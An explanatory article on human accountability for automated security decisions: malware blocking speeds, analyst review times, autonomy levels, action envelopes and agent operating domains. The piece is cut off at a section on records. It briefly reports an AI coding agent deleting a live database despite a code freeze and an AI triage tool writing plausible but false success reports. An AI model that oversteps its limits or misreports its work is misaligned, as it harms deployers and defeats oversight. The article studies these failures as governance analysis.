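# Human accountability for AI decisions made too fast for human review

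## How automated malware blocking works and what accountability for it means

Human accountability for automated decisions means that identifiable people have to explain and justify what software does, and may face consequences for it. The simplest arrangement is for a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, but some software has to act too quickly for that. A car that brakes to avoid a collision cannot wait for the driver's consent, and an antivirus program has to stop a harmful file before the file runs.

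Malware is software written to do harm, for instance by stealing passwords or encrypting a company's files for ransom. In automated blocking, software stops a file, a connection or an account without waiting for a person's approval. It can treat something harmless as a threat, which is called a false positive, or let something harmful through, which is called a missed threat. The organisation that supplies the security tool is the vendor, and the organisation that uses it under its own authority is the deployer. Large deployers usually have a security operations centre, a team that monitors the organisation's systems and responds to attacks.

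Since nobody approves each block, vendors and deployers need other ways to keep people accountable: limits they set beforehand, records, alarms, later review, explanations, appeals, and a named person who answers for the outcome. How well these work depends a good deal on what happens in the seconds after someone opens a file.

### From opening a file to a verdict

When an employee opens an emailed program on a computer running Microsoft Defender Antivirus, software on the computer checks the program first. According to Microsoft, this local layer includes small machine-learning models that classify programs within milliseconds, rules that look for traits of known malware, and an emulator that unpacks a program to show how it would behave. If these can determine whether the program is malicious, the check ends there.

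If they leave doubt, Defender sends a description of the file to Microsoft's cloud service. The description includes the file's size, its signer, its hash (a fingerprint computed from the contents, which is the same for identical files) and the program that launched it. More specialised models in the cloud then assess the description, and Microsoft says they often produce a verdict within milliseconds. When the description is not enough, the service can request the file itself, and models that read the whole file classify it within seconds. The service can also detonate the file, which means running it in a sandbox (a sealed-off test machine) and scoring its behaviour.

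Depending on the configuration, the file either stays blocked until the cloud service returns a verdict or opens while the analysis continues. If the file is blocked, Microsoft limits the wait to 10 seconds by default and lets an administrator add up to 50 more, after which the file may run. The US Defense Department requires the full 50 extra seconds, according to the configuration rule in Tenable's *Microsoft Defender AV must enable extended cloud check*. A person therefore chooses the time limit, though not the outcome for each file, and in doing so trades longer interruptions of harmless work against the risk that malware runs before a verdict arrives.

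The models produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes an example from a ransomware outbreak. After the sandbox run, a neural network classified the file as malware with 90.7 per cent confidence, which was high enough for the cloud service to start blocking it. When a tenth customer downloaded the file, fourteen minutes after Defender first encountered it, the service blocked it immediately. From then on, the service could block the file by its hash alone. A higher threshold would have let more malware through and a lower one would have blocked more harmless programs, so whoever sets the threshold chooses which error will be more common.

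Once the software classifies a file as malware, it stops the file from running and usually quarantines it, moving it to a place where it cannot run but an administrator can restore it. It also writes an alert to a log or console that the security operations centre can read, though the alert may go unread. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) presents a cost model of malware detection in which a correct block before the file runs takes no analyst time, on the assumption that quarantine requires no follow-up. That assumption is sensible for estimating costs, but a security team cannot use it to decide in advance which blocks to review, because it learns which ones were correct only by reviewing them.

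The same study offers a check on vendors' claims about speed. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with funding from the US Navy, Bridges and colleagues tested six commercial detectors that run on the user's machine against 100,000 files, half of them malicious. They delivered each file to a fresh virtual machine, waited about 90 seconds and then ran it. Five products had median detection times ranging from under a second to 55 seconds. The sixth did nothing until the file ran and then took about 9 seconds. The terms of the competition kept the products anonymous, so it is unclear whether Defender was among them. In this test, missed threats were far more common than false alarms. More than 99 per cent of what each product flagged was malware, but the six caught only between 45 and 65 per cent of the malware they met.

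### How long a person needs

Analysts are slower, though how much slower depends on what counts as reviewing a file. The most useful measurement is in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023), in which 110 people played a game that involved sorting 20 programs into harmful and harmless using sandbox reports. The 38 experts took 29 minutes on average, or about 87 seconds a file, and got 80 per cent right. Nobody got all 20 right. The paper also cites earlier research in which professionals often classified a file in under 30 seconds. All of these times start with a finished report on the screen.

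Dealing with an alert from start to finish takes longer, because the analyst also has to work out what else happened on the machine and write it up. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) gives a typical window of one to five minutes per alert, for teams that receive thousands a day. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of security operations, assumes 10 minutes for a low-severity alert: two for initial sorting, five for analysis and three for documentation. It warns that there is no standard method for measuring this effort, and that most industry figures record elapsed time instead of work. Li, Shen and colleagues worked with the security operations centre of a large internet company, and in *SherAgent* (2026) they report 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert. Bridges and colleagues assumed half an hour. Working out everything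 a malicious program does is a separate task, which takes an expert around 10 hours according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020).

Even the 30-second glance takes longer than Defender's default 10-second hold, and the 87-second expert judgement takes longer than the 60-second maximum. A deployer could still, in principle, hold every suspicious file until an analyst reviewed it, because an unopened file does no harm. But at thousands of files a day, people would wait a long time for harmless ones, so volume is at least as much of an obstacle to human approval as speed.

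Once malware is running, delay itself becomes dangerous. Bridges and colleagues modelled the damage as rising fastest one minute after the program starts. They assumed this curve rather than measuring it, but if it is roughly right, a 10-minute review would end after most of the damage was done.

### From blocking files to containing attacks

Antivirus programs have blocked known malware automatically for decades. Microsoft (2014) described products that sent a small packet of information about an unusual file to a server, which replied with an instruction to block it or not. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) describes a client that could upload the suspicious file itself for rapid analysis. Recent AI has made these programs better at catching unfamiliar malware, but they were blocking files, with people finding out afterwards, long before that.

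AI agents that respond to attacks are a newer development. They carry a task through several steps, such as gathering evidence, choosing a response and executing it. The responses can include cutting a machine off from the network, suspending an account or revoking credentials. A wrongly quarantined file may hold up one employee, but isolating the wrong server can take a service away from every customer who uses it. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed framework for governing such agents, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent isolates an important server because files on it are being renamed en masse, which is typical of ransomware, when the renaming is actually an approved data migration.

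Kang and colleagues distinguish between agents that only propose actions, agents that take quickly reversible actions, such as isolating a single machine, and agents that take high-impact actions, such as freezing an account on which a critical system depends. They write that "fully unattended cyber defense is not yet ordinary practice", while teams of people and machines with bounded roles are becoming relevant to operations. This is a judgement about the field, not a count of deployments, so some organisations may have gone further.

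It does fit what Li and colleagues describe. The system they deployed, built on a large language model, had handled 53,849 real alerts over several months, each in under four minutes. It reconstructs how an attack began but does not contain the attack. People spot-checked 10 cases a day, 980 in total, and confirmed more than 96 per cent of the investigations as successful. There was good reason to check, because the company's previous AI tool had reported a high success rate for itself that people could not confirm. When they audited its work by hand, they could verify only 64.7 per cent, mainly because the model had written plausible but false reports.

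Even so, pressure to drop per-action approval is growing. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes tools that find a software flaw, write a fix and then send it to a person for review. The article argues that this person now limits the speed of the whole defence. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, which shows the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack falling from a year around 2021 to under a day in 2026. That figure concerns patching and is of little use for judging how quickly a security team must isolate a machine. But the general argument, that an attacker who does not wait for approval outpaces a defender who does, applies fairly well to isolation too.

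### What it means to be accountable

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but his definition works for software too. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into much the same steps and adds that the consequences can be positive as well as negative.

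A false positive might lock a payroll clerk out of a program on the morning salaries are due. The software cannot be the actor, because it has no duty to justify itself and nothing to lose. The actor could be the head of security who approved the threshold, or the vendor whose model produced the score. The forum could be the company's management, a regulator or a court. If the clerk complains to a help desk that has no power to get an answer from anyone, there is no forum. If the head of security gives a full explanation to managers who cannot act on it, there can be no consequences. Either failure can happen even if the company keeps excellent logs.

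Bovens's definition does not require the actor to have approved the decision beforehand, but it does require some conduct to explain. When no person looked at the clerk's program, the conduct to explain is that of the people who chose the product, set the threshold and the holding time, and decided who would watch the alerts. The Cipher Brief's article reaches a similar conclusion about military systems, arguing that if an operator cannot really verify what a machine proposes, responsibility rests more heavily on those who built and tested the system and those who authorised its use. Naming the operator as the decision-maker then gives investigators somebody to blame but does not tell them much about why the decision went wrong.

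Moving accountability back to earlier choices like this creates a difficulty. The head of security may be able to justify the threshold, because it gets nearly every block right, but not the particular block that hit the clerk. People disagree about whether the clerk is also owed a justification for that block, and a deployer that evaluates its system only in aggregate has in effect decided that the clerk is not.

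### Approving a decision and correcting it

The usual term for human involvement here is "human in the loop", but people use it for very different arrangements. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting these by what would happen if the person did nothing. With a human in the loop, the decision cannot take effect without the person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, and the person can prevent, change or override what it does. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

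Requiring an analyst's approval and allowing an analyst's veto can look almost identical in practice. One product might isolate a machine only if an analyst approves, while another might isolate it unless an analyst vetoes within 30 seconds. An influential older scale of automation treats these as neighbouring levels, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role has changed in kind. If the analyst is away, for example, the first product isolates nothing and the second isolates every machine it flags.

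Neither position guarantees that the person does any good. Someone who clicks "approve" on every alert without thinking is in the loop, since nothing happens without the click, but Baum and Laux would not call this "human oversight". They reserve that term for cases where a person is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. This distinction also bears on legal duties of oversight.

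Corrections can come at different times:

- **During operation (synchronous).** A person watches the system work and can step in before a particular decision takes effect.
- **Afterwards (asynchronous).** A person reads the logs every day or every week and changes how the system will behave from then on, for instance by adjusting a setting or having a model retrained.
- **In advance (anticipatory).** A person sets the limits within which the system may act, such as an action envelope, the set of actions that an accountable person has authorised it to take alone.

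Baum and Laux illustrate the last of these with emergency braking. The driver cannot intervene in the moment, but someone can adjust the brakes' sensitivity and trigger distance. This counts as correction, and not just design, only if people can see how the system behaves in use and revise the limits accordingly. A blocking threshold meets that standard if the deployer reconsiders it every month, but not if nobody can change it after installation.

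Correction during operation is mostly unavailable for file blocking, given the times above. Review afterwards is feasible, but it cannot change a block that has already taken effect. If the software blocks the payroll program at 9:00 and an analyst reviews the case at 11:00, the analyst can restore the program and change the rule to prevent a repeat. Both are new decisions that apply only from 11:00 onwards, so the clerk has still lost two hours. Baum and Laux point out that elapsed time does not determine which kind of review this is. If the software marked suspicious programs at 9:00 but blocked them only at noon, a review at 11:00 could still prevent the block, and they would class it as delayed correction during operation.

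Later review helps even less when the system misses a threat. In the 2017 ransomware case, the cloud service classified the file as malware in time to protect the tenth customer, but too late for the earlier downloads. An administrator can release a file from quarantine but cannot go back and stop a program that has already encrypted a disk. The value of later review to the person affected therefore depends heavily on reversibility, meaning whether and how quickly people can undo the action and its effects.

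### A day's blocks in numbers

Suppose a deployer's software checks 10 million files a day and blocks 20,000 of them, of which 100 are harmless. Suppose also that an analyst needs three minutes to review each block, the average time allowed per file in Aonzo and colleagues' game. Reviewing every block would then take 1,000 hours a day, which would require 125 people to spend entire eight-hour shifts on review.

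The example's 10 million files a day is realistic for a very large organisation. Bridges and colleagues estimated, from a year of logs covering about 30 machines, that a detector meets some 50,000 files per machine per year, so roughly 73,000 machines would produce that volume. The example's accuracy is somewhat generous. Its software wrongly blocks about one harmless file in 100,000, while the best product in the Oak Ridge test flagged about one in 10,000, a rate calculated from the published results. The test used software downloaded from the web, though, and the files on an office machine are probably more familiar. Vendors deal with much larger numbers. Microsoft says that Defender blocks five billion threats a month, and reviewing each for three minutes would take more than eight million hours a day.

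Even with the 1,000 hours, a full review might not help. The experts in Aonzo and colleagues' game misjudged on average 1.7 of the 11 malicious programs and 2.3 of the 9 harmless ones. At those error rates, reviewers of the 20,000 blocked files would correctly release about 74 of the 100 harmless ones and wrongly release about 3,000 pieces of malware. Real reviewers would surely release less malware, since the game deducted points for looking at more evidence and hid most of the antivirus results. But the software in the example is already right about 99.5 per cent of the files it blocks, so a reviewer who can overturn its decisions has to be extremely good at recognising malware for a full review to do more good than harm.

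Reviewing the 100 mistaken blocks would take five hours if anyone knew which ones they were. Only one in every 200 blocks is mistaken, so a deployer has to search for them, for example by sampling blocks or waiting for users to complain. Neither that search nor the full 1,000 hours of review would find any missed threats, because those are among the 9.98 million files that the software allowed.

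## Deciding in advance what the system may do alone

A person cannot approve 20,000 blocks a day but can decide in advance which kinds of block the software may make. For example, a head of security could authorise an antivirus program to quarantine any file on an office computer that its model scores above 90 per cent, provided that an administrator can restore the file within an hour. She could also exclude the servers that run payroll. She cannot know which harmless files the program will stop, but she can estimate how many, and she has to be able to explain why stopping the malware is worth, say, 100 mistakes a day.

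Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that an accountable person should decide in advance which actions the system may take alone, a set called the action envelope. An action qualifies if the organisation can reverse it within a time it can tolerate. The system takes these actions immediately, and people audit them later. Any other action waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the system may not take it. Some attacks will therefore succeed because nobody was willing to authorise the only response that was fast enough.

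One argument for an envelope is that having people approve every action works badly. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people supervising automation that is usually right stop checking it properly, and that experts do this as much as novices. He predicts that at high volume, people who audit a sample of actions will catch more errors than people who approve every one. He says what result would refute this prediction, but he has not tested it.

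### Five levels and five criteria

Ghanem's scale of autonomy has five levels:

- **Manual (L0).** A person performs the action, perhaps using information from the machine.
- **Advisory (L1).** The machine proposes an action, and a person decides and acts.
- **Approved autonomy (L2).** The machine prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves. Ghanem wants the person to form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation.
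- **Bounded autonomy (L3).** The machine acts alone inside the envelope, while a person can veto or halt it.
- **Full autonomy (L4).** The machine acts, and people find out afterwards or not at all.

A person is in the loop under approved autonomy and on the loop under bounded autonomy. Ghanem thinks most arguments about "human oversight" are really about which of these two arrangements people mean, and that the answer should depend on the action.

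He uses five criteria to set the highest level an action may reach. Consequence is how much harm a wrong action does. He considers reversibility the most important criterion, because an error that people can undo is only a setback. Time-criticality is high when a competent person would need more time to review the action than is available, so approval is not an option.

A decision is verifiable if something independent of the acting model can check it. A second detector is only useful as a check if it makes different mistakes from the first. To measure this, Ghanem divides the rate at which the second detector misses the first one's errors by the rate at which it misses errors that somebody planted independently. A ratio of one means the two detectors fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. Buying the second detector from a different vendor does not guarantee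 a low ratio, because vendors often train their models on overlapping data.

The last criterion, adversarial exposure, is whether an attacker can influence the information the system acts on. It also covers actions that alter the system itself, such as changing a detection threshold.

Ghanem's rule for combining these is roughly as follows. Full autonomy requires an action that is easy to undo, does little harm if wrong, has a reliable independent check and is hard for an attacker to manipulate. Bounded autonomy is available when there is no time for review and the action is easy to undo or verify. It also covers actions that miss only one condition for full autonomy. Approved autonomy is for actions that are harmful if wrong or hard to undo, provided there is time for an informed review. The machine should advise but not act when it has no good independent check and either the stakes are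 high or an attacker can shape its inputs. People always keep certain decisions, including changing the envelope, accepting the remaining risk, replacing a model and disabling a control.

The accountable owner defines "high" and "low" and records the definitions. Two companies can therefore follow the rule and still give the same action different levels, which Ghanem acknowledges makes organisations harder to compare.

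### The rule applied to four actions

Ghanem rates the isolation of a production server himself. The other ratings in this table come from applying his rule to common responses.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Undoing it | Time for review | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file | Usually low | Easy | Too short | Bounded |
| Delete a file | Varies | Impossible without a copy | Ample once the file is in quarantine | Approved |
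| Isolate a production server | High | Depends on whether restoration works | Often too short | Bounded if the deployer has tested automatic restoration, otherwise approved |
| Revoke every account in a company | Very high | Slow | Varies | Approved or advisory |

Quarantine suits bounded autonomy because it is urgent and easy to reverse. It cannot have full autonomy, since attackers write many of the files that the software judges. But quarantining an unfamiliar file can also meet Ghanem's conditions for advice only, because there may be no independent check within the available seconds and an attacker may have designed the file to be misclassified. Ghanem does not say which level applies when an action meets the conditions for both. The sensible reading is that the action may have the highest level whose conditions it meets. His examples suggest this too, because he gives bounded autonomy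 to blocking a network source, where an attacker also shapes the input. If the lower level applied instead, no antivirus program could block an unfamiliar file on its own.

Deletion is hard to reverse, but a quarantined file can wait until the next day for a person to approve its deletion. The case is harder when the file exactly matches known malware. If the match counts as a reliable check, deletion fails only the reversibility condition for full autonomy, so the rule would allow bounded autonomy. That fits poorly with Ghanem's definition of an envelope as a set of reversible actions. The match may also be less independent than it looks, since a model may have put the fingerprint on the list of known malware. A deployer loses little by waiting, so it has little reason to use this exception.

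For the production server, Ghanem requires a person's approval if restoration has not been tested, but approval only works if there is time for it. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), intrusions using automated attack tools can go from a first foothold to data theft in minutes. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says in the same article that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. A deployer that has not tested restoration can keep the approval step, but it should expect approval to come too late in a fast attack. It has to test restoration first if it wants a fast response.

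Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent wrongly revokes every account. Many login systems ask for a one-time code that depends on synchronised clocks. In their example, the clocks drift during maintenance, so employees' codes begin to fail. An agent with authority over the whole company mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and locks everyone out. The failed logins cannot confirm an attack, because they look much the same in both cases. Reissuing thousands of credentials afterwards is slow.

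Kang and colleagues would remove company-wide revocation from the agent's default authority and require two people to approve it. While waiting for approval, the agent could limit the rate of login attempts, ask for extra proof of identity or block only the sources of the suspicious attempts. These narrower responses make the larger decision less urgent, much as quarantine makes deletion less urgent. Before giving a machine authority over an action that is both urgent and irreversible, a deployer should look for a smaller action that gives people time to decide.

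### Limits that software can check

An AI system may break a limit that exists only as an instruction. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The data survived because the platform had a snapshot. The vendor then separated development data from live data, improved data recovery and added a mode that let the agent plan but not act. After these changes, preventing a repeat depended much less on whether the agent followed instructions.

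SecODD, the framework from Kang and colleagues, expresses limits in a form that software can check before each action. They borrow the idea from self-driving cars, whose manufacturers specify the conditions in which a car may drive itself. The formal definition is:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

Here A is the set of asset types, such as laptops, servers and accounts. T is the set of time periods, D is the set of data-sensitivity levels and P is the set of responses. The multiplication signs mean every combination of one item from each set. For example, three asset types, two time periods, two sensitivity levels and four responses give 48 combinations. The operating domain, ODD, is whichever of these combinations the deployer permits, so the deployer can let the agent isolate laptops at any hour but servers only when no maintenance is under way.

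In one worked example, the agent may observe, raise alerts, slow traffic and isolate individual machines, but only on non-production equipment and during normal operation or approved quiet periods. It may not act alone during maintenance, migrations or software deployments, or where sensitive personal data or trade secrets are involved. If it lacks current information about planned changes, it goes back to giving advice.

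The agent is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person approves them. In the reversible state, it acts alone, provided people can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it can take serious actions that somebody has authorised beforehand, with mandatory review afterwards. In the halt state, it stops and keeps only minimal authority. Alarms, a person's override or a failed integrity check on an update can move it between states.

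Kang and colleagues are more permissive than Ghanem about high-impact actions. Ghanem would not let a machine take a harmful, hard-to-reverse action alone unless something independent could verify the decision. Kang and colleagues allow such actions in principle if the deployer meets seven conditions, including independent testing and tamper-evident logs. But they also require two people to approve any high-impact action that affects identities or customer-facing systems, so the "automated" state is close to ordinary approval for much of what a company would worry about.

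### A migration that looks like ransomware

Kang and colleagues tried the framework on their hypothetical case, in which an approved migration renames many files at once and an agent mistakes this for ransomware. The agent may take only reversible actions. It isolates the server from the network, ends users' sessions and freezes the account the service runs under, and customers lose the service.

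Kang and colleagues conclude that the agent acted outside its domain, because the deployer had not included the migration period in the limits. Nobody had written a rule against acting during a migration, but the conclusion makes sense if every combination is prohibited until somebody authorises it. The software has to follow the same rule. An agent that treats missing information as permission will isolate the server, and the auditors will only establish afterwards that it should not have.

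The example also fails in a way that Kang and colleagues do not discuss. An agent authorized to take only reversible actions freezes a critical service's account, although they elsewhere give such a freeze as an example of a high-impact action. Checking each response separately would have stopped the freeze, whether or not anyone had told the agent about the migration.

The framework also has an exception for emergencies. A strong sign of ransomware, together with a fresh attestation (a recent signed statement about a system's condition), can temporarily allow the agent to isolate production equipment that is normally off limits. The exception is reasonable because ransomware on a production server needs a fast response. But mass renaming of files is a strong sign of ransomware, so a harmless migration could also trigger the exception. Deployers therefore need to test their exceptions against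 false alarms at least as carefully as their ordinary limits.

Kang and colleagues propose limiting the agent to giving advice when information about planned changes is missing, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything. They would also suspend its authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical equipment.

How much a second sign helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose that mass renaming and heavy disk activity each cause a false alarm on one server in 100 per day. If these false alarms were independent, both would occur on one server in 10,000 per day. But if half of each kind came from migrations, which cause both signs at once, both would occur on about one server in 200, some 50 times as often. A sign that migrations do not produce, such as a ransom note or a connection to a known criminal server, would be a better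 second sign.

Limiting the agent to giving advice during maintenance also has a drawback, because an attacker who learns the schedule can strike when the agent may not act alone. The schedule can also be wrong. If a migration approved until 2:00 is still running at 2:30, the agent's information is current but wrong, and the rule about missing information does not help.

Some of the missing context is about the business, and security staff may not have it. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at Dariel, says that a company's leaders have to identify which processes must not be interrupted. For the others, leaders should accept that perhaps one or two per cent of the agent's actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. If the agent isolates 300 laptops a month, that would mean wrongly cutting off three to six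 employees. The leaders' decision is much easier to question later if they state this number than if they only say they accept "some risk".

### Revising limits in use

No owner will foresee every migration, so the limits have to change as people learn from the system's behaviour. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe this as a repeating cycle in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They write about AI agents in general, using the running example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence.

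In the specification phase, the person responsible writes a "normative agenda". It contains the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and the triggers for handing a decision to a person. She can test a draft on simulated cases before using it. In the runtime phase, the agent acts under the agenda. In the inspection phase, she examines what the agent did, with input from the people it affected, and revises the agenda for the next round. Some inspections can happen daily and others every few months, or when the organisation changes.

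The purpose of inspection is to find patterns that no single action reveals. The correspondence agent in the example has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it mostly turns away students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader had never written down that students should have priority, and she discovers the omission only when she looks at the whole week. Similarly, a security agent might have a defensible reason each time it isolates a programmer's laptop, since programmers often run unusual tools, but over a month the programming team might lose far more working time than anyone else.

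Baum and colleagues set three requirements for this cycle. The owner must be able to write the agenda as reasons that can have exceptions, people must be able to compare the agent's actions with it, and revisions must take effect promptly and reliably. A log of a million justifications that nobody can read does not meet the second requirement. They conclude that the organisation should postpone deployment if the available technology cannot meet all three.

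Baum and colleagues' first requirement conflicts with the approach in SecODD. Kang and colleagues define a set of permitted combinations. A simple program can enforce this set exactly, but it will miss circumstances that nobody listed. Baum and colleagues consider a closed list of rules inadequate because a consideration that supports an action in one case can count against it in another. An agent that weighs reasons might recognise an unscheduled migration, but the deployer would then depend on the agent's interpretation, and an attacker could try to manipulate it.

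For file quarantine, a closed list is probably enough. For an agent with many possible responses, a deployer could let the agent weigh reasons within limits it cannot override. Baum and colleagues allow for this, since they want both an agent that responds to reasons and external restrictions such as sandboxes. Their account is philosophical, though, and they do not test whether organisations that follow the cycle make fewer mistakes.

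### Official caution and disagreement in the industry

In September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *One does not simply defend agentically*, a post by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, on how far defenders can rely on AI agents. Chismon begins by observing that attackers mostly face technical problems while defenders face political ones. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon argues an attacker's software can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect.

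Chismon concludes that, for now, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He says some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that took down the same systems, except that "the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

The NCSC advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts. It lists five factors for judging the risk of automating an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The first three largely overlap with Ghanem's consequence. The list leaves out his time-criticality, so it doesn't help a deployer judge the danger of waiting. That omission matters most for isolating machines, where the dangers of acting and of waiting are both large.

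According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Chismon also wants research into how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk, including whether AI can analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect. A deployer with that proof could close an unused route automatically without fear of cutting anyone off. Otherwise, the deployer is relying on not having seen anyone use the route so far, and could cut off a supplier that connects once a year.

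The September advice is consistent with what the NCSC said before and after it. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* summarises the interim guidance from August, in which the NCSC told organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent will have and how much risk they accept before choosing safeguards, and to keep the ability to stop the agent immediately. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reported that the NCSC expected AI defence to eventually become the best answer to automated attacks, but wanted organisations to get basic security right first.

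Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs partly rebutted Chismon in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*. He agrees that the difficulty is organisational, but thinks defenders can reduce it by approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions beforehand and testing how to undo them. This is essentially an action envelope. Whether it answers Chismon depends on how often a deployer can be confident that an action is low-risk.

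Security chiefs had already disagreed about removing human approval at RSAC 2026, a security conference in March. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that Francis deSouza, who heads security products at Google Cloud, called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defence processes during an AI-driven attack. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said having a human in the loop was not a long-term solution for operations at scale. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's security chief, said his company had already dropped human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases". Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx doubted that most organisations were mature enough to remove people entirely. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society would not let an agent lead his defence today, but he thought part of his job was to make that possible later.

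Khalfan was talking about selected cases and Boda about the whole defence process, so a company could reasonably follow both. DeSouza's employer sells automated security products. Only Khalfan described what his organisation does, and the article does not say which cases PayPal chose or how well they have gone.

Randall Degges of the software security company Snyk proposed using evidence to decide when an AI system may act alone. A company would log the AI's decisions, ask a person whether they would have made the same ones, and consider removing the person as agreement approached 100 per cent. This is better than relying on a vendor's assurances, but it works only for frequent decisions because it requires a large sample. If reviewers agreed with 3,000 representative decisions in a row, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of disagreement was below one in 1,000.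 An antivirus program can produce that many decisions in a morning, but a company that isolates one production server a month would need 250 years to collect them.

The rate at which reviewers agree with the machine doesn't measure its accuracy either. The experts in Aonzo and colleagues' game classified 80 per cent of programs correctly, so a perfect machine would have agreed with them only 80 per cent of the time. Real analysts with better tools would do better, but if they agree with the machine on nearly all difficult cases, the most likely explanation may be that they are copying its answer. The agreement rate would be more trustworthy if reviewers decided before seeing that answer, as Ghanem recommends. The company would still need to weigh mistakes by their consequences, because one wrong decision about a payroll server can do more harm than hundreds about individual files.

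Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that the defences that prevent even the fastest attacks do not need AI. He points out that malware has spread by itself since at least 1988. Worms still spread too fast for a person to approve each response, but his argument suggests that a deployer can reduce the number of urgent decisions. Roth makes a similar case for removing services, plug-ins and permissions that people do not need. For example, if a company switches off a server it no longer uses, nobody has to decide whether an agent may isolate it.

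### Undoing the action but not its effects

Letting a system take reversible actions on its own is only as safe as the owner's definition of "reversible". Suppose an agent wrongly isolates a payroll server at 2:00. An administrator notices at 8:00 and reconnects it in four minutes. The action was reversible in software, but the company has lost six hours of processing and may have missed a payment deadline.

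SecODD's recovery measure would not show this. Kang and colleagues measure from when someone starts to undo the action until the system is back in a safe state, four minutes in this case. In their migration scenario, recovery passes the audit even though customers lost the service. An owner who cares about the people affected should limit the length of the whole interruption, measured from when the agent acts.

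One way to enforce such a limit is to make the action expire. Ghanem gives the example of a network block that ends automatically. If the attack is still going on, the system can block the source again, so expiry does little harm. Expiry is much riskier when the action is disconnecting a server that may be infected, because reconnecting it could let ransomware spread. The owner has to weigh a longer interruption if the alarm is false against a larger infection if it is real, and may want the agent to wake someone instead of reconnecting the server by itself.

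Small actions can also add up. An agent with permission to isolate any laptop could isolate 400, one after another, and stay within its authority each time. The SecODD domain applies to each action separately and doesn't include a running count, although Kang and colleagues identify the lack of a cap as one of the faults in their account-lockout example. Ghanem includes rate limits in some envelopes. A cap of 20 laptops an hour would prevent the agent from shutting down an office by mistake, but it would also slow the agent's response if a worm really had infected 400 laptops. The owner can reduce this delay by letting the agent continue past the cap with a person's approval, so that the person makes one decision about a large event instead of 400 small ones.

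### Limits that widen without a decision

Deployers will want a system to do more as it proves useful. Ghanem accepts this, but wants every expansion of what the system may do alone to be a formal decision, with a record of who made it. Otherwise a team could raise a cap from 10 machines an hour to 15, then 25, then 40, each time after a difficult week, without anyone deciding that 40 was acceptable.

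What the envelope covers can change without anyone editing it, and a record of edits will not show this. A test server might begin to serve customers while still labelled "non-production", and the agent could then isolate it without asking anyone. A vendor might replace its detection model, so that the same 90 per cent threshold stops different files. Ghanem reserves the decision to replace a model for people, but a company using a cloud antivirus service cannot approve every update its vendor makes. Someone at the vendor has to make that decision, and the company can ask for notice of major changes and watch for sudden shifts in what the software blocks.

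Authority can also widen through habit. If analysts approve every isolation within two seconds for six months, the machine is in practice acting alone, even though a person's approval is recorded each time. Ghanem describes this drift from approving actions to monitoring them to reading summaries, and attributes it to complacency and to pressure to remove a slow step. He suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is known to be wrong. If the machine is wrong in one case out of 50 and reviewers have approved 1,000 in a row, they have probably let about 20 mistakes through.

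A deployer can guard against all of these by giving the envelope an end date. The agent's authority would then lapse unless the owner renewed it after seeing which machines the agent had isolated, which exceptions it had used and how many of its actions people had reversed. An owner who renews without reading that list has still widened the limits without deciding to, but the renewal is signed and dated.

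## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

An owner who renews a system's authority needs to know how the system used it, and a payroll clerk who lost a program on payday wants to know why. Both depend on what the software recorded when it acted. A month later, the model and settings will probably have changed, and the file may be gone.

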